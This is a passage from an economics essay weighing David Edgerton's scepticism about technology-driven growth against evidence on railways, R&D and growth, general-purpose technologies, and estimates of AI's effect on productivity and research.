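where θ measures how strongly trade falls as shipping costs rise. A county therefore scores highly if it can reach many people cheaply. Donaldson and Hornbeck then measured how much farmland rose in value as market access improved, on the theory that landowners would capture the gains. They estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have caused an annual loss worth 3.2 per cent of output. Hornbeck sets this beside a figure of 2.7 per cent from Fogel, which matches Fogel's estimates for farm freight alone. A very different method had produced nearly the same answer.

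Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, found a much larger effect by dropping both earlier studies' assumption that an extra dollar spent on labour and materials produced an extra dollar's worth of goods. Census records from 1860 to 1880 showed that manufacturers' costs averaged only about 80 per cent of their sales. They interpret the gap as a sign that factories were inefficiently small, perhaps because they charged high mark-ups or had trouble borrowing. If another $80 of inputs would produce $100 of goods, a railway that leads a factory to buy those inputs creates $20 of value that doesn't appear as a saving on freight.

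The study defines productivity as the value of output minus the cost of inputs. From 1860 to 1880, counties where market access grew more also became more productive, with a one-standard-deviation difference in access growth associated with a 20 per cent difference in productivity. To estimate the national effect, Hornbeck and Rotemberg had to use a model of the whole economy, and the answer depends on what would have happened to the population:

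- If the population had stayed the same, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower without railways. Adding Fogel's 2.7 per cent for the direct cost of transport gives 8.2 per cent, about three times his figure.
- If the population could fall until workers were as well off as before, the productivity loss would have been 26.7 per cent, or about 12 years of growth at the rate manufacturing achieved. The population would have been 66 per cent smaller.
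- If the population had been a third smaller, roughly as if immigrants and their American-born children had been absent, the loss would have been 14 per cent.

Fogel's extra canals would have made up only 12 per cent of the largest loss.

The 26.7 per cent figure is an extreme case, as Hornbeck and Rotemberg acknowledge, and it depends on the gap between costs and sales being a real inefficiency. Without that gap, the model would show no productivity loss beyond the direct cost of transport. The calculation also assumes that farms were as inefficient as factories. If only factories were inefficient, the loss falls to 16.5 per cent. The exact number is uncertain, but the objection to Fogel doesn't depend on it. His assumption of unchanged traffic was supposed to guarantee an overestimate, but it doesn't if cheap transport leads other industries to expand in useful ways. Hornbeck concludes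 that social savings "are not a meaningful upper bound".

Edgerton can therefore no longer use 5 per cent as an upper limit on what railways contributed. His dates might still hold on a narrow reading, since a loss of 8.2 per cent at 4 per cent growth means a delay of only about 2.2 years. But in the same scenario, with the population unchanged, workers in the model are also about a third worse off, a loss that would have taken far longer than two years to make up. Edgerton did call Fogel's calculation rough, and his argument about paper clips doesn't depend on it. But railways are still his main numerical evidence that a technology can dominate its field and add little to the economy, and they now look like a poor example.

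The newer research fits Edgerton's emphasis on use in one respect. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found little sign that railways made factories technically more efficient. Most of the gain came from using more labour and materials in existing kinds of production.

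## Whether new inventions drive growth, and what follows for AI

If American factories gained from railways mostly by doing more of what they already did, the number of inventions a country produces may explain little of its growth. Edgerton argues this in *The Shock of the Old*, writing that the most innovative nations of the twentieth century "have not been the fastest growing".

His figures come from an earlier essay. Edgerton (1996), in *Myths of decline*, attacked the belief that Britain fell behind because its elite neglected science. In the mid-1960s British firms spent 15 per cent as much of their own money on research and development (R&D) as American firms did. German firms spent 14 per cent, and French and Japanese firms 10 per cent. Edgerton gives no growth rates, but Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001) does:

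| Country | Firms' own R&D spending, mid-1960s (US = 100) | Yearly growth in output per person, 1950–73 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 2.5% |
| Britain | 15 | 2.4% |
| Germany | 14 | 5.0% |
| France | 10 | 4.0% |
| Japan | 10 | 8.1% |

Japan had nearly twice Britain's population, so its firms spent little more than a third as much per head as British firms did. Yet Japan's output per person grew more than three times as fast as Britain's.

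The usual explanation is that countries can use inventions made elsewhere. Japan and Germany started the period much poorer than the United States and could adopt methods that American firms had already paid to develop. Edgerton thinks most of Britain's relative decline came from other countries becoming more like Britain. But countries that are catching up tend to grow faster whatever they spend on research, which limits what can be concluded from the table. Britain might have grown even more slowly without its laboratories. Borrowing inventions also doesn't fully explain any country's growth. Nuvolari and Vasta describe an Italy that invested little in science and technology, but also relied on low wages and much unskilled labour.

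A better test has to compare countries with similar incomes. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to extract 54,079 inventions from Wikipedia, with the date and country of each. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's population produced half the inventions. Between 1950 and 2000, output per person rose about elevenfold in Japan and sixfold in China, though neither country invented much per person. Switzerland invented far more per person than other countries but grew at an ordinary rate.

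However, Buera and colleagues found that countries tended to grow faster after a decade with more home inventions, even after allowing for income and recent growth, although the link was weaker in modern times. Growth in other countries also tended to rise after the leading country invented more. These findings are correlations, and Wikipedia over-represents inventions that became famous, which is the bias Edgerton finds in popular timelines. Still, they support his claim about rankings and count against any stronger claim that home invention is irrelevant. Gavin Cameron's 1996 survey, *Innovation and Economic Growth*, similarly concluded that the benefits of research cross borders, but that firms in the same country gain more than foreign ones.

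Edgerton's evidence is about how growth differs between countries. It doesn't show that the world could grow without invention, or how much of the world's growth comes from new inventions. A country can use inventions made elsewhere, as Japan did when its firms licensed the transistor from an American company, but the world as a whole has no outside source of inventions.

### General-purpose technologies and the missing growth

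Economists trying to explain economic growth often emphasise a few general-purpose technologies, usually steam, electricity, and information and communication technology (ICT). Edgerton thinks the list is arbitrary. He asks why it includes the steam engine rather than the heat engine, a class that also covers petrol engines, diesels and turbines. The list seldom includes lathes, metallurgy or synthetic organic chemistry, though many kinds of factories rely on them. The boundaries between the technologies are also vague. If telephones and radio count as part of electricity because they need it, it is hard to say where electricity ends and ICT begins.

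The theory also had to explain why rich economies grew more slowly from the 1970s to the 1990s, when commentators were announcing a computer revolution, than in the 1950s and 1960s. Some people said the statistics missed the effects of computers, but statistical offices checked their methods and decided that they were recording them. Others said the effects would come later, as electricity's had, but in Edgerton's view a later date is not evidence of what causes the effects or how large they are. Without a time limit, the claim also can't be refuted, because any slow decade can be called too early.

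Crafts did much of the measuring that Edgerton asked for. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), he estimated how much steam added to the growth of British labour productivity, counting both investment in engines and improvements to them. It added about 0.01 percentage points a year between 1760 and 1800, 0.02 between 1800 and 1830, 0.2 between 1830 and 1850, and 0.4 between 1850 and 1870. The peak came about a century after James Watt's engine. More than half of the peak figure came from railways, so Edgerton is right that the estimate depends on what one counts as part of the technology.

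Later technologies had larger effects than steam. In *Artificial Intelligence as a General-Purpose Technology* (2021), Crafts estimated that electricity contributed nearly one percentage point a year to growth in the United States in the 1920s. He put ICT's contribution at about 0.8 points a year between 1974 and 1995, and 1.5 between 1995 and 2004. Even in the earlier period, when the effect of computers was supposedly missing, ICT added more to growth than steam ever had. This is a serious problem for the view that no technology matters much to the whole economy, but less of one for Edgerton's doubts about single inventions, because ICT includes chips, software, networks and thousands of improvements to each.

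### Small effects that add up

In 2017 a member of the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence asked what people should know about AI when preparing their children for work. Edgerton answered that each new technique would have "a small effect in relation to the total economy", according to the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. He thought it would be a disservice to tell parents that AI would largely determine whether their children found jobs, as people had once said about aeroplanes, space rockets and IT. He said Brexit would probably matter more.

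Inventions together can produce most growth even if each has a small effect. Suppose an economy grows at 2 per cent a year because fifty inventions each add 0.04 percentage points. Removing one would reduce growth to 1.96 per cent and leave output about 2 per cent lower after fifty years, while removing all fifty would end growth and leave output about 63 per cent lower.

The best alternative to a real invention is also usually another invention, so removing inventions one at a time makes each look less important. Fogel estimated that railways saved little because Americans could have used canals instead.

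Edgerton concluded that governments should be wary of betting heavily on one technique. He told the committee that Britain had massively over-invested in atomic energy and supersonic transport. British Airways and Air France effectively got Concorde for free, and airlines said they couldn't fly it at a profit even on those terms. He also suggested that Britain might have trained too many scientists and engineers, since so many went to work in finance.

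Edgerton was just as wary of claims that Britain had special strengths that it could exploit. He had once examined this claim about the biosciences and found that five or six rich countries were at roughly the same level. He guessed that the same was true of AI but said he didn't know, and when Lord Hollick asked him to name Britain's particular strengths in AI, he said he couldn't answer. Peter McOwan, a computer scientist giving evidence with him, said Britain's machine-learning community was so strong that large technology companies were hiring away its lecturers.

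Edgerton also pointed out that Britain might be able to use AI without inventing it. He had long distrusted treating technology as a national contest. *The Contradictions of Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism* (Edgerton, 2007) classed both attitudes as ideologies. The history of Japan and Italy supports his advice, but the benefit of using foreign AI also depends on the terms of sale. A country that buys AI from a few foreign companies could lose much of the benefit to high prices, or lose access altogether in a dispute.

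### Estimating what AI adds

One can estimate AI's effect on the economy in much the same way as Fogel estimated the railways':

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saved on those tasks

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, did this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks in the American economy, weighted by their value, and another that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years. That gave 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Two experiments, on writing and on customer support, suggested an average saving of 27 per cent in labour costs. Since labour was only a little over half the cost of the tasks, the total saving on them was about 14.4 per cent:

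0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over ten years

That is about four months' growth in an economy growing at 2 per cent a year. Acemoglu lowered the figure to 0.53 per cent because he expected AI to save less on harder tasks.

The method is still useful, but his inputs are out of date. The experiments tested chatbots and writing aids from the early 2020s, which could draft a reply but couldn't carry out a long piece of work. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs, since doubling both the share of tasks and the saving would quadruple the gain, to about 2.6 per cent.

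Later estimates are mostly higher. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) estimated that AI would raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (OECD, 2025) estimated that it would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries best placed to use it. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimated that AI could add 1.8 points a year in the United States, based on how much time Claude seemed to save in a sample of conversations. In January 2026 it cut this to 1.0 to 1.2 points after allowing for tasks on which Claude failed.

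Anthropic's lower figure is still about fifteen times Acemoglu's yearly figure, though the two measure slightly different things. Acemoglu estimates the productivity of labour and capital together, while Anthropic estimates output per hour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI will take on and how much time it will save.

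Official statistics can't yet show how much AI will raise productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, but this left it only 1.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, slightly below the average annual growth since 1947 of about 2.1 per cent. A gain as small as Acemoglu estimates would be too small to detect in these figures, whereas an extra percentage point of growth a year should become noticeable within a few years. The 2025 data are consistent with Edgerton's remark in June 2026 that AI had not yet had a major impact, at least on productivity.

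### When an invention helps people invent

The strongest reply to Edgerton is that all these calculations may leave out AI's most important effect. They estimate how much more cheaply people could do existing tasks, and assume that AI doesn't affect when other inventions arrive. If AI speeds up invention, a world without it would also lack the inventions it helped to produce, or get them later.

Suppose that AI, in the earlier example, saves almost nothing directly but makes useful inventions arrive 50 per cent faster. Growth rises from 2 to 3 per cent, and after twenty years output is about 22 per cent higher than it would have been. A calculation based only on the tasks AI performs would miss nearly all of this gain. Crafts took the possibility seriously in 2021, when he discussed AI as a potential "invention of a method of invention".

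Bell put a version of this to Edgerton, using the historian Adam Tooze's description of AI as a "technology of technology". Edgerton accepted that this made AI different from a steam engine, but doubted that it was the first of its kind. He said that people have long studied machines and processes in general to improve them, and that processing information has been central to life for centuries.

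Edgerton is right that earlier inventions, such as the industrial laboratory and the computer, helped people invent other things. But these precedents don't show that the effect is small. If laboratories made invention much faster, that is a reason to expect a lot from AI.

By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI could do research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

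The results in mathematics were more dramatic. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year.

These findings make it hard to treat AI as just another labour-saving technique. They are evidence about what AI can do, but don't show that the economy is growing faster. Most famous mathematical problems have no immediate commercial use. At OpenAI, the work that agents can't do limits the overall gain. Even if agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly, people would still have to do the other 54 per cent, so the research would be finished only about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54).

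Edgerton's earlier work suggests a better reply than the one he gave Bell. Inventors already produce far more than any society adopts, so more inventions may add little to growth if the difficulty lies in testing, funding and using them. Buera and colleagues offer some support. In their model, barriers to adopting inventions explain nearly nine-tenths of the differences in output per person between countries by 1900. But a larger supply of inventions gives people better options, and AI may also make testing cheaper. How much cheaper is uncertain, and can't be determined by counting solved problems.

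### Who decides

Edgerton told the Lords that the public had "a perfect right, indeed a duty" to reject most of the techniques on offer. When Baroness Grender said Parliament had to make sure a future generation was ready to embrace change, he disagreed. He thought Parliament's job was to give people choices, and that nobody should educate the public about a future "that we already know is going to exist". He also said competition between companies and government research programmes almost certainly did not lead to the best technical development.

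Edgerton wanted a partial return to the years after 1945, when, in his view, people believed they could decide together how to improve society. They would discuss which machines they wanted and which people should control them. That question of control concerned him more than Wilson's worry, in 1963, that machines would control people. He warned that discussing the ethics of technology can be a way of avoiding its economics and politics. He also complained of a general lack of will to control private corporations in the public interest, although governments knew how.

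Edgerton's argument for refusal works best when people can see what they are refusing. A city can keep driverless cars off its streets, but a country would find it much harder to refuse AI that foreign firms use to design the goods it imports. A company that declines to use AI may also lose business to one that uses it. His advice that Britain could use AI without inventing it is in tension with his concern about control. A country that buys all its AI from abroad can regulate how people use it at home, but will have little say in what its suppliers build next.
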